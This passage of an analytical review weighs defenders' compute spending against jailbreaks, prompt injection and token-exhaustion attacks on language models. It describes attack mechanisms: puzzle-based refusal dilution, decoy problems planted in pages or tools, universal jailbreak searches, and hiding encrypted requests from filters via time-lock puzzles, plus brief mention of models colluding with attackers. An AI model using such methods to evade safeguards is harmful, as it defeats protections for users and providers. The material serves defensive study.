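This is a strong attack, but the success rates don't show that long reasoning makes it work. The puzzle also disguises the request, and adapting to the target's replies helps most attacks. When Zhao and colleagues varied the effort level of GPT-5-mini, the attack succeeded on 72% of 50 requests at minimal effort, 76% at low effort and 68% at high effort. The highest and lowest rates are only four requests apart, so effort made no clear difference in this test.

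Qwen3-14B's internal activations provide better evidence for their explanation. The researchers took the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests as a "refusal direction". Removing this direction from the activations raised compliance with harmful requests from 11% to 91%, and adding it to the activations on harmless requests cut compliance from 94% to 1%. The strength of the activations along this direction is therefore a reasonable gauge of the model's tendency to refuse.

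They then gave the model a puzzle followed by a request, and varied the length of its written reasoning about the puzzle. As the reasoning got longer, the refusal signal weakened for harmful requests and barely changed for harmless ones. The model's attention also shifted from the words of the harmful request toward those of the puzzle. Disabling the parts of the network where this shift was clearest weakened the refusal signal more than disabling randomly chosen parts. Zhao and colleagues call the effect "refusal dilution".

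However, all the added reasoning in this experiment was about the puzzle. The experiment shows that a lot of irrelevant reasoning weakens the refusal signal, but it does not show what the same amount of reasoning about the request would do.

Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing that in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* They split harmful requests into fragments, scattered them through text from old books, and asked the model to describe the procedure the fragments implied. The model had to reason about the fragments to work out the request. The table shows how often GPT-OSS-120B avoided fully carrying out the request.

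| Added text | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 91% | 92% |
| 64,000 tokens | 12% | 40% | 63% |

Both papers may be right. The irrelevant text made the model much less safe, as dilution would predict, but reasoning about the fragments restored much of its safety. In a related test on GPT-OSS-20B with 16,000 tokens of text, the model failed to recognise the harm in 72.7% of responses at low effort and 13.0% at high effort. The attack's overall success rate fell from 93% to 24% while the reasoning became 12.5 times as long. If attempts were independent, these figures would give an exchange slope of about 0.5.

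The length of a model's reasoning probably matters mostly because it affects the content. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, found that fixing part of the reasoning made a model's decision to refuse or comply much more predictable. In distilled models, small differences in the opening sentence could determine that decision. Yang and colleagues also had their model write new reasoning while they pushed it towards compliance, which reversed 94% of refusals. When they stopped pushing but kept the new reasoning, 48% of the effect remained. Reasoning can therefore preserve a bad decision as well as a good one, and an attacker may gain more by influencing its content early than by only making it longer.

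### Running up the bill

Some attackers want to make the defender pay for a great deal of computation, or leave too little for other users, rather than get a forbidden answer. A larger reasoning budget lets these attackers waste more computation.

*ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write short, natural-looking questions that cause very long reasoning. One version's questions averaged 60 tokens and produced about 17,100 tokens of output, or roughly 287 for every token of input. That ratio overstates how unusual the attack is, because ordinary questions also get replies much longer than themselves. The attack produced six to seven times as many tokens as ordinary questions did. Problems from a mathematics competition already produced about 11,900 tokens, so someone could do much of the same damage just by submitting hard math problems.

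If the attacker let the target finish responding in every test during training, each test would take longer as the attack improved. In one sequence of seven prompts, the time rose from 23 to 191 seconds per prompt. Liu and colleagues avoided this by training a small network to predict the length of the reasoning from an open model's internal state before the model began to answer. Each prediction took about 0.2 milliseconds, so the defender's extra reasoning added almost nothing to the attacker's training compute.

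In Kumar, Roh and colleagues' (2025) *OverThink*, the attacker is a third party who hides a time-consuming but harmless problem in a web page or a code repository. The model solves the problem in its reasoning, then answers the user's question correctly, so the user has no obvious reason to complain. The attack multiplied the number of reasoning tokens by up to 13, 46 and 12 on three sets of questions, and by up to 17 in coding agents. Problems that people find hard did not always use the most tokens. Three reasoning models used an average of about 21,100 tokens on a Sudoku puzzle and 8,900 on a problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

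The largest reported increase in output tokens is a factor of 658, in *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). The attacker controls a tool that an agent uses. The tool's responses repeatedly prompt the agent to make another lengthy call before the tool returns the correct result. With Mistral Large, one set of tasks took an average of 57,255 output tokens instead of 87.

The factor of 658 is so high largely because the model normally used only 87 tokens. Attacked runs used between about 57,000 and 90,000 tokens for all six models in the study, but the factor was only about 65 for a model that normally used 1,298. Most of the extra tokens were in tool calls rather than reasoning, so a lower reasoning budget would do little to prevent the attack. At the $270 per million output tokens that Kumar and colleagues give for GPT-5.5 Pro, one of the most expensive models, 57,255 tokens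 would cost about $15, compared with two cents for 87. The agents still completed most of their tasks, but other jobs on the same computers ran at roughly half their normal speed. The experiments used a simulator with simple tools, so the effect on a commercial agent could differ.

### What caps can do

The obvious defence is to limit the length of each reply. Liu and colleagues simulated a server where 10% of requests were attacks and the rest were short factual questions.

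| Longest reply allowed | Attackers' share of computing time | Fall in ordinary requests served |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 27.4% | 28.5% |
| 8,000 tokens | 43.0% | 34.1% |
| 16,000 tokens | 57.2% | 44.7% |
| 32,000 tokens | 64.3% | 49.8% |

These figures imply that an attack took about 16 times as much computing time as an ordinary request under the highest cap, and three to four times as much under the lowest. The difference would be smaller on a service whose users mostly asked hard math questions, but a low cap would do more harm there because it would cut off legitimate work.

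A cap on each reply isn't enough for an agent, which may produce hundreds of replies in one task. If each reply can have M tokens and a tool can prompt n replies, the total can reach nM. Zhou and colleagues therefore tested limits on the tokens and tool calls in a whole session. The limits bounded the compute an attack could use, but the attack still worked on most models by using up whatever the limits allowed.

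Detecting the attacks is harder. In tests on one model, filters that checked both the question and the start of the reply caught only 1.6% of Liu and colleagues' attacks. Monitors that looked for suspicious or unsafe behaviour caught less than 3% of Zhou and colleagues' attacks, which raise the defender's bill but contain nothing unsafe. Filtering retrieved pages can remove a generic decoy problem, but Kumar and colleagues also wove decoys into information the model needed, so removing them could damage the answer.

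The defender also has to decide what happens when the model reaches the cap. If a distraction has used up the whole budget and the defender uses budget forcing, the model may answer without having considered its safety rules, so a cap meant to save money could help a jailbreak. Ending the request without an answer avoids this, but then an attacker can plant a decoy on a popular web page and deny answers to everyone who asks about that page.

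Billing affects who has a reason to attack. A customer who pays for every reasoning token gains little by wasting them, but one with a flat monthly subscription can pass nearly the whole cost to the provider. Charging by the token removes that incentive but doesn't protect against a poisoned page or tool, because the victim pays for the wasted tokens.

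## Where else can a defender spend compute, and what does it cost?

Besides lengthening the model's own reasoning, a defender can use extra compute to generate many candidate answers and return the safest, put the decision to a vote, have a second model check the answer, or run a small classifier that only looks for attacks. Small classifiers have the best published results for the least compute, although each covers only the subjects its developer trained it on. They can also pick out the few queries that warrant longer reasoning, which can cut the compute used for that reasoning by a factor of about 70, even after counting the classifier's own compute.

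### Searching for a safer answer

In *Saffron-1*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) defended Llama 3 8B against an attack that supplies the first ten tokens of a harmful reply and has the model continue. The simplest defence they tried was to sample several continuations, score each with a small safety model, and return the best. They also tried beam search and Monte Carlo tree search, which score partial answers and extend the promising ones. Both searches work well on reasoning problems, but here they did worse than sampling. When each defence used about 90 TFLOPs, the attack succeeded roughly 50% of the time against sampling, 70% against beam search and 80% against tree search. The two searches call the safety model repeatedly as an answer grows, and those calls use up the compute budget.

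SAFFRON-1, the paper's own method, is a beam search in which one call to a safety model scores every possible next token. It performed better as it kept more candidates.

| Candidates kept | No search | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 89.7% | 82.7% | 66.7% | 49.7% | 33.6% |

If compute grows in proportion to the number of candidates and attempts are independent, going from 1 candidate to 64 gives an exchange slope of about 0.2, which is close to the slope QwQ-32B got from longer reasoning against prompt injection.

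The starting price is also high. SAFFRON-1 needed about 60 TFLOPs to bring attack success down to around 40%, and the best of the other methods needed about 190. An 8-billion-parameter model takes only about half a TFLOP to write the 32 tokens allowed for each answer, so the defender uses over a hundred times as much compute and still loses two times in five. The attack was static, too. Someone who knew about the search could look for harmful replies that the safety model rates as harmless. (The comparisons across budgets used a tenth of the benchmark, apparently about 32 prompts, though the methods ranked in the same order on the full set.)

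### Votes and second opinions

Majority voting improves answers to mathematics problems, but Qiu and colleagues point out that safety questions are usually open-ended, with no fixed answer to count votes for. A defender can still use voting to settle a yes-or-no question, such as whether to refuse. Suppose the defender makes five slightly altered copies of a prompt, and an attack works on each with the same independent probability. The attack succeeds against the majority vote if it works on at least three copies.

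In a majority vote over five copies, an attack that works on 20% of copies would win about 6% of votes, while one that works on 60% would win 68%. Voting therefore stops most attacks that depend on luck but helps reliable ones. In the Best-of-N tests described earlier, a prompt that had worked once worked again only about 20% of the time, so a vote should stop most such prompts, at about five times the compute. But an attacker who knew about the vote would keep searching for a prompt that works on most copies. With the image defence DiffPure, a vote over purified copies likewise helped only until researchers switched to a different attack.

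The defender could apply a much stricter rule and refuse if any one copy looks dangerous. A harmless request would then have five chances of being wrongly refused, so an error rate of 1% per copy would become nearly 5% per request.

A second model can also check the exchange against a written policy. OpenAI's technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard describes a model that does this by reasoning about the policy. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better, according to the report. Making the checker larger didn't help much. The versions with 120 billion and 20 billion parameters both scored 82.9% on one moderation test, and the smaller one was slightly ahead on another.

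Checking everything with a capable model takes a lot of compute. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes monitors on all of GPT-6 Astra's tool-using traffic outside the company, "with significant compute cost". These monitors look for unauthorised actions by the model itself, so they are evidence of how much compute universal checking takes, but not of how it affects attackers.

### Constitutional Classifiers

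Anthropic's system is the best-documented example of the lower-compute approach. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used one classifier to check Claude's prompts and another to check its replies. The "constitution" is a plain-language list of permitted content, such as explanations of school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as how to acquire restricted chemicals. A language model writes examples of both kinds and adds translations, paraphrases and known jailbreak styles, and the classifiers learn from the results. The output classifier reassesses the reply at every token, so it can stop a reply partway through.

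The paper's best-known figures come from two versions of the defense. The first was a prototype, which outsiders attacked for an estimated 3,000 hours or more. Anthropic invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten forbidden questions. Nobody got it to answer all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype also refused harmless requests far more often than later versions did.

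The second version was practical to deploy. It increased inference compute by 23.7% and raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In automated tests it blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It didn't go through the 3,000 hours of red teaming, so those results don't show how much resistance a 23.7% overhead provides.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, cut the overhead by checking in stages. If a cheap check costs c₁ per query, an expensive one costs c₂, and the cheap check passes on a fraction f of the traffic, then

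average cost = c₁ + f × c₂

In the initial staged system, the first-stage classifier used about a third as much compute (c₁) as the second-stage classifier (c₂) and passed on about 10% of exchanges. Average compute per exchange was therefore about 0.43 × c₂, with over three quarters of it used by the first stage. The production version replaced the first-stage classifier with a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of activations that the guarded model has already computed. For a model with 27 billion parameters, a probe needs about 377,000 FLOPs per token, whereas a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, so c₁ is practically zero. The probe passed on 5.5% of traffic, which brings the average to little more than 5.5% of c₂.

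The probe, which takes little compute, can flag many harmless exchanges because it doesn't refuse anything by itself. The full system refused only about one in 110 of the exchanges that the probe escalated. The main weakness is that an attack the probe misses never reaches the second classifier.

| System | Compute for checking (older system = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Real traffic refused |
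|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading prompt and reply together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

A jailbreak counts as serious here if it got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. If the older system's compute overhead was close to the 23.7% reported in 2025, the newest system adds less than 1% to the compute of the model it protects.

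The saving in compute is well established, but the gain in robustness is less certain. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, but would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the questions and prizes changed between rounds. The drop in refusals is smaller than it first appears, because the paper compares its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, while its own version of the older system refused only 0.073%.

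Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest system and found one serious jailbreak, whose finder needed 30 hours. An attacker who hired the whole group and waited for a success would have to pay for roughly all 1,736 hours. The time needed by the most able or luckiest tester hasn't risen much from the older system, where four jailbreaks that answered all eight questions took their finders 27 hours on average. Experts outside the bounty programme still found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier system with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method that works on the best-defended systems.

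A successful attack can also lower the quality of the model's answers. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks of the kind that had beaten the older classifiers, and Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one and 49% under the other.

These classifiers cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they would not block a planted instruction to forward someone's email. But longer reasoning can in principle apply to any rule the model has learned or been given.

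### A worked bill

Suppose a service answers a million queries a day, one in 10,000 of them is hostile, and the defender wants to add 2,000 reasoning tokens to each answer. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists a price of $40 per million output tokens. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) lists $10 and $0.50 for two cheaper models. The table's costs are based on the assumption that reasoning tokens are priced the same as other output.

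| Price per million tokens | Extra reasoning on all queries, per day | On the riskiest 1%, per day |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | $80,000 | $800 |
| $10 | $20,000 | $200 |
| $0.50 | $1,000 | $10 |

At the top price, reasoning longer about every query costs about $29 million a year. Since 100 of the million daily queries are hostile, the defender pays about $800 per hostile query. These figures use customer prices, and the provider's own costs are presumably lower. Some of the money also buys better answers for honest users.

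Picking out the riskiest 1% also costs money. If an ordinary answer is 1,000 tokens long, the service's basic bill is $40,000 a day. A check with the same overhead as the 2025 classifiers would add about $9,500 a day, and one with the newest system's estimated overhead would add about $330. With the newest system, the selective policy therefore costs around $1,130 a day in total.

If the extra reasoning halves the attack success rate from 10% to 5%, applying it to every query prevents five successful attacks a day at a cost of $16,000 each. If the check flags 90% of hostile queries, the selective policy prevents 4.5 attacks a day at about $250 each. Even if the check flags only 10% of hostile queries, the selective policy costs about $2,300 per prevented attack, still much less than reasoning about every query.

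But the cost per prevented attack can be misleading. A skilled attacker will learn to write requests that don't trigger the check, and the selective policy then provides no extra reasoning. A defender can accept this for spam or mild abuse. If a single success could be catastrophic, spending the $80,000 may be reasonable, although the slopes measured so far suggest that it would buy little robustness for most models.

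At least 9,900 of the 10,000 flagged queries would be harmless. Extra reasoning would only delay the users who sent them, whereas refusing them all would be intolerable. Anthropic takes a third approach with Fable 5.2 and sends many flagged biology and cybersecurity queries to less capable models. This uses no extra reasoning and denies the attacker the stronger model's abilities, but honest biologists lose them too unless they apply for verified access. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes sorting by account as well as by query. Accounts that look risky get a model that refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests, and the company's monitors read more of their history.

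Some of the compute a defender uses doesn't depend on traffic. OpenAI reports using over 700,000 GPU-hours (in Nvidia A100 equivalents) to search for universal jailbreaks before it released GPT-5.6. Spread over a billion queries, that would be about 2.5 GPU-seconds per query, and the amount per query falls as the model answers more of them.

### What the attacker pays

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) give the attacker's costs in dollars. They randomly combined 67 known jailbreak techniques and tested 1,000 of the combinations on four leading models. They counted a combination as universal if it worked on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one field, such as explosives or cyberattacks.

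| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Average cost of finding one | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | Over $14,000 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | Over $14,000 | 0 |

Expertise helped more than compute here. When experts chose the combinations, the share that worked rose from 6.3% to 77% on Grok and from 1.8% to 46% on Gemini. That would cut the cost of testing to about $5 and $11, respectively, excluding the experts' pay. But many of the expert combinations probably repeat the same few ideas. The $14,000 is a minimum only for this kind of random search. The researchers left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which could be cheaper or succeed where this method never would.

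The spread also shows how an attacker can avoid a well-defended model. Someone who only needs a model of roughly this ability will pay $58, however much Anthropic and OpenAI spend on defence. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) concludes that the safety of the market depends heavily on the weakest models available to attackers.

AISI's figures in expert hours show a similar spread. In the two biological-misuse tests behind the 40-fold increase mentioned in the first section, the first system took an expert 10 minutes to jailbreak and the second took over 7 hours. The first test mostly involved finding and applying a publicly known jailbreak, while the second required a new one. AISI attributes the increase to added layers of defence, including classifiers and training models to reason about safety rules, and to faster repairs. It doesn't separate their effects, so a defender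 can't use the 40-fold figure to decide which of them to spend more on. Progress outside biology has been much slower. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, an AISI researcher says that recent models from different companies take from about 30 minutes to five hours to jailbreak.

Neither hours nor dollars per jailbreak is the attacker's final price, because a jailbreak is reusable. A simple model of the cost of each successful use is

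cost per use = F/m + n(q + bc)

F is the one-off cost of finding the jailbreak, and m is the number of times people use it before it stops working. Each use takes n attempts at a price of q, and each attempt has a probability b of getting the account closed. Replacing a closed account costs c.

Seven hours of expert work at an assumed $100 an hour makes F $700. If the jailbreak works 1,000 times before the developer fixes it, the first term is 70 cents. If the developer fixes it after ten uses, the term is $70. The faster fix therefore raises this part of the attacker's cost as much as making the jailbreak a hundred times harder to find. Transfer to other models lowers this cost, because it raises m and one company's fix doesn't remove the jailbreak everywhere.

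Bans and identity checks raise the second term. Suppose n is 2, q is 12 cents and b is 1%. The term is 64 cents if accounts cost $20 each, but about $10 if identity checks raise the price of a usable account to $500. Bans matter even more during the search. The testers of Anthropic's newest classifiers made 198,000 attempts for one serious jailbreak. If only one attempt in 1,000 had led to a ban, they would have lost nearly 200 accounts.

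Account bans also make longer reasoning more valuable. If reasoning doubles the number of attempts an attacker needs, it also doubles the number of bans, so the same exchange slope in queries costs the attacker far more on a service that closes accounts. Rate limits slow the attacker down instead of adding expense. A thousand attempts at 100 a day take ten days, unless the attacker can spread them over several accounts. The numbers in these examples are invented because developers publish very little about how often they ban attackers or how long bans delay them. AISI lists banning among the safeguards but doesn't measure its effect.

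None of this applies to someone running an open model on their own computer. It hardly applies to prompt injection either, because a person who plants instructions in an email or a web page doesn't need an account with the company that runs the model.

### Six thousand emails

A public challenge provides a few real figures for that last case. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Irarrázaval (2026) describes inviting anyone to email his assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and try to make it reveal the contents of a secret file. His only special defence was a few lines of instructions, such as never to reveal credentials because of something in an email. Over 2,000 people sent more than 6,000 emails, and the secret never leaked.

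Processing the emails cost him more than $500, or about 8 cents per attempt, while the senders paid practically nothing. Unlike the attackers in the previous section, they weren't trying to run up the defender's bill. Google also suspended his mail account for three days because of the unusual traffic.

If every email had the same independent chance of success, 6,000 failures would put that chance below about 0.05% with 95% confidence. An attacker would then need at least 2,000 emails on average, which would cost the defender about $170 to process. This is a good result against ordinary attackers but weak evidence about skilled ones. Irarrázaval had told the assistant not to reply, to save money, so senders got almost no feedback and couldn't adapt. He thinks 20 emails in a real exchange would be more dangerous than 20 single attempts. The assistant also had unusual warning, because after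 about 500 emails it noted in its memory that they looked like a security exercise. At first it also read the emails in batches, where one obvious attack made it suspicious of the rest.

The software developer Simon Willison (2026) adds that 6,000 failed attempts don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attack will fail. In the contest reported by Dziemian and colleagues, participants succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against the most robust model. At that rate, 6,000 emails would have produced about 30 leaks. The two results don't conflict, because the tasks and models were different, but a defender who expects determined attackers should plan for the contest's success rate.

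## Can extra computation guarantee robustness?

The curves in the previous sections come from particular attacks, and a better attack could change any of them. A guarantee must hold against every attack of a given kind, including those nobody has tried. A defender can get a guarantee for an image classifier by running it many thousands of times per image, but the guarantee covers only small changes to the image and doesn't carry over to open-ended conversation. Cryptographers have proved that no guarantee can hold for every model when the filter computes much less than the model it guards.

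### Voting over noisy copies

The standard method for images is randomised smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the tightest possible guarantee for it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The defender makes many copies of the input image and adds random noise to every pixel value in each copy, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A classifier, which can be of any kind, labels every copy, and the most common label is the answer.

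A small change to the image barely shifts the cloud of noisy copies, so it can't change the vote much. Suppose the classifier labels a noisy copy "cat" with probability p, and an attacker then moves the image a distance d, measured as a straight line through the space of all its numbers. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier would lose the most votes. It is one with a flat boundary between "cat" and everything else, at right angles to the attacker's move. Even for that classifier, the probability of "cat" after the move is

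Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution function. This stays above one half, so "cat" keeps its majority, as long as d is less than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

For example, R is about 1.16 when σ is 0.5 and p is 99%. The proof assumes nothing about the classifier, so the guarantee holds within that radius regardless of how much computation the attacker uses or whether the attacker has the weights.

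The defender has to estimate p from the votes, and this takes most of the computation. If the true probability is p, all n copies get the label "cat" with probability pⁿ. After n unanimous votes, the defender can therefore rule out only the values of p for which pⁿ is below α, the accepted risk of error. The lower bound on p is α^(1/n), which caps the radius at

R ≤ σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

With α at 0.001, the caps are as follows.

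| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Largest radius the defender can certify |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |

Going from 1,000 copies to 100,000 raises the cap by only 55%, and doubling the 1,000-copy radius would take about 16 million copies. If we treat distance as the attacker's budget, the slope between 1,000 and 100,000 copies is about 0.1. The extra copies let the defender prove more of the smoothed classifier's existing robustness, without making it more robust.

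Adding more noise directly increases the radius but also obscures the picture. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues' best classifier for a radius of 0.5 was correct and certified on 49% of images. Their best classifier for a radius of 3 was correct and certified on only 12%, and its accuracy on unaltered images was 44%, compared with 67% for the first. Even a radius of 3 is small. An attacker who changes every number in a standard ImageNet picture by 8/255, the common limit mentioned earlier, moves it a distance of about 12.

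Certifying one ImageNet image with 100,000 copies took 110 seconds. Getting a label from 100 copies, without a certified radius, took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier gave no label for 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker can cause this by altering an image so that the vote is nearly tied.

Researchers have since extended smoothing to other kinds of change. *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) cites work on certificates against altered patches and image transformations, and on a training method that aims for a larger certified radius. These certificates still require stating in advance which changes the attacker may make.

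### Why the certificates don't transfer to language

Smoothing protects inputs that are close to a known original. A jailbreak usually has no original, because the attacker writes the whole prompt. The number of changed words is also a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. Inserting "not" can reverse an instruction, while translating it into French changes nearly every word but preserves the meaning.

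Images have a milder version of this problem. *Lecture 18* (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), notes from an MIT course on cryptography and machine learning, gives the example of a stop sign. A few stickers change the image more than any plausible distance limit would allow, but they don't change what the sign means. With no limit, the attacker could repaint it as a yield sign, and no classifier could be expected to call it a stop sign. The right limit would allow any change that preserves the sign's meaning, but such a limit is hard to define formally.

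Smoothing also needs a vote, and for open-ended requests the vote can only be on a yes-or-no question, such as whether to refuse. The certificate would guarantee only that nearly identical prompts get the same verdict, so an attacker's rephrased prompt could fall outside it. Smoothing would also be expensive, since 100,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $1,000 at $10 per million tokens.

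### Filters that compute less than the model

The practical classifiers in the previous section save money by using much less computation than the model they protect. Ball, Gluch and colleagues proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) that this gap in computation rules out a general guarantee of robustness. The revised version is *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026).

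In this threat model, a filter reads each prompt and either rejects it or passes it to the model. The filter's developer can query the model freely during training but can't see its weights. The filter has to let ordinary prompts through and run much faster than the model. If the model takes t steps per token, the filter takes fewer than about t^ε, where ε is a constant below 1.

The theorem shows that for any sufficiently varied source of ordinary prompts, there is a model and an attacker whose prompts get harmful answers from that model, and no filter this fast can distinguish the attacker's prompts from ordinary ones. The attacker needs only about as much computation as the ordinary source and shares no secret with the model.

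The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Someone can make such a puzzle quickly, but solving it takes a long and predictable time, even with many processors. In the best-known version, from 1996, the maker multiplies two large primes, p and q, to get n, and picks a number r. The solution is

r^(2^t) mod n

which means squaring r a total of t times and keeping only the remainder after division by n each time. As far as anyone has shown publicly, a solver who doesn't know p and q has to do the squarings one after another. The maker can first reduce the exponent 2^t to its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1), which makes the calculation short however large t is.

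In a toy example, p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10. The solver squares ten times and gets 16. The maker divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 60, keeps the remainder of 4, and calculates 2⁴ = 16.

In Ball and colleagues' proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request using the puzzle's solution as the key, then disguises the puzzle and the encrypted request as a string of random digits. Text generators use random numbers to choose words, so the attacker generates an ordinary prompt using these digits instead. The model in the proof recovers the digits from the prompt's words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. A filter that could detect these prompts could also distinguish the disguised digits from random ones, which the puzzle's security makes impossible for any filter without time to solve it.

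One word isn't always enough to recover the binary digits the attacker used. If a word has a probability of 3/4, for example, three of the four possible pairs of digits lead to it. The proof's sampling method carries the leftover randomness into the choice of the next word, so none is lost.

### How much the filter theorem rules out

The model in the proof is contrived, since its designers built it to look for hidden puzzles. In their notes on a lecture by Gluch, Marinov and Fitzgerald point out that the theorem doesn't show that any given deployed model is breakable. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents the result as covering every filter-based system and every future technology, which is broader than the theorem.

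Ball and colleagues reply that an outside body can't inspect a company's model, so its filter has to work on any model, and a single counterexample shows that it doesn't. This is a good argument about a regulator that filters models it doesn't trust, but it matters less to a developer that trains both the model and the filter. The theorem also covers only filters that can't see inside the model, so it doesn't apply to Anthropic's newest classifier system, which also reads the guarded model's activations.

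A filter on the model's replies can read the harmful answer, but a second theorem from Ball and colleagues shows that such a filter can still fail, even if it uses more computation than the model. The theorem assumes that harm is hard to recognise in the text, for instance because the model has hidden its answer in another time-lock puzzle for the user to solve later. Ball and colleagues accept that output filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognise, so the theorem has little bearing on a model that writes out weapon instructions in plain English.

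The 2025 version also has stronger theorems in which the model cooperates with the attacker through a shared secret or a published key. These rule out any filter whose running time is polynomial in the key length, including filters much slower than the model. A developer who suspects the model of colluding with attackers therefore could not solve the problem by giving the filter more compute.

Ball and colleagues conclude that developers must invest at least as much in safety as in capability. The theorem supports only part of this. It shows that a much faster filter can fail, but not that an equally powerful one would succeed, and aligning such a filter could be as hard as aligning the model. The theorem also concerns how the two running times grow, so it doesn't cover a filter that always used 1% of the model's t steps, which would eventually exceed t^ε. That filter would still fail on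 a puzzle that needed all t steps.

Longer reasoning could widen the gap between the model and the filter. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning makes 10,000 passes in sequence, whereas a small classifier can read a prompt in one. The extra passes give the model more opportunity to apply its rules, but also to decode something that the filter lacked the computation to decode.

### The cryptographic discoveries of 2026

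The filter theorem depends on the puzzle being secure. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that researchers at both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The Rupture Brief (2026) points out in *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* that the two companies didn't identify the affected algorithms, so it is unclear whether the weaknesses affect factoring or repeated squaring. A fast way to factor n would break the 1996 puzzle by letting a filter take the maker's shortcut. A faster way to do the squarings would also break it.

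The theorem would probably still hold, because it requires only that some secure time-lock puzzle exist. Ball and colleagues cite newer puzzles based on learning with errors, a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Researchers consider this problem a candidate for resisting quantum computers. According to the joint statement, the weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattice cryptography. Some of those standards rely on closely related lattice problems.

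Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two earlier attacks, one on a signature scheme called HAWK and one on a shortened version of the AES cipher. The proof that fast filters must fail uses neither. Breaking every time-lock puzzle would remove that proof but wouldn't provide a working filter.

### Detecting an attack or answering correctly anyway

A defender could use a filter to decide whether an input is an attack, or use extra resources to answer correctly whether or not it is one. Longer reasoning is meant to do something closer to the second. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, call these approaches detection and mitigation, and connect mitigation with Zaremba and colleagues' work on inference compute.

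In a three-round game, a developer trains and publishes a model, an attacker studies it and sends an input, and a defender responds. The defender is either a detector or a mitigator. A detector succeeds if it flags every input the published model would get wrong. A mitigator can produce its own answer, and succeeds if it answers correctly or flags the input. Neither may flag more than a few ordinary inputs.

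For classification, a defender who can detect attacks can also mitigate them, and vice versa. To turn a detector into a mitigator, the defender gives the published model's answer and flags whatever the detector flags. To turn a mitigator into a detector, the defender compares the mitigator's answer with the published model's. If one answer is "cat" and the other is "dog", at least one is wrong, so the defender flags the input.

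Disagreement can provide a guarantee even without a distance limit. Marinov and Fitzgerald describe a 2020 defence that looks for two classification rules that both fit the training data but classify the new input differently. If it finds such a pair, it gives no answer. The guarantee requires the true rule to belong to a family of limited complexity, and more complex families need more training data.

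Disagreement between models is useless as a warning when a question has many right answers, because two good language models will almost always write different replies. Gluch and Goldwasser proved that mitigation can then be possible even where detection is not. They constructed a task with levels of difficulty, in which every valid answer to a question at level k is also a question at level k + √k or higher. A developer needs about K training samples to answer questions up to level K.

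The attacker begins with an easy question, feeds the model's answer back as the next question, and repeats this until the model fails. The attacker then encrypts the question that the model failed on. Half of all ordinary questions in this task are encrypted too, so a detector can't tell how hard this one is, even with far more samples than the developer used for training. A mitigator can collect about √K fresh samples after the question arrives and answer a little beyond the published model's limit. This is enough, because the attacker can't get much beyond that limit either. If K is a million, √K is only a thousand. (The encryption is of a special kind that lets the mitigator work on the question without decrypting it.)

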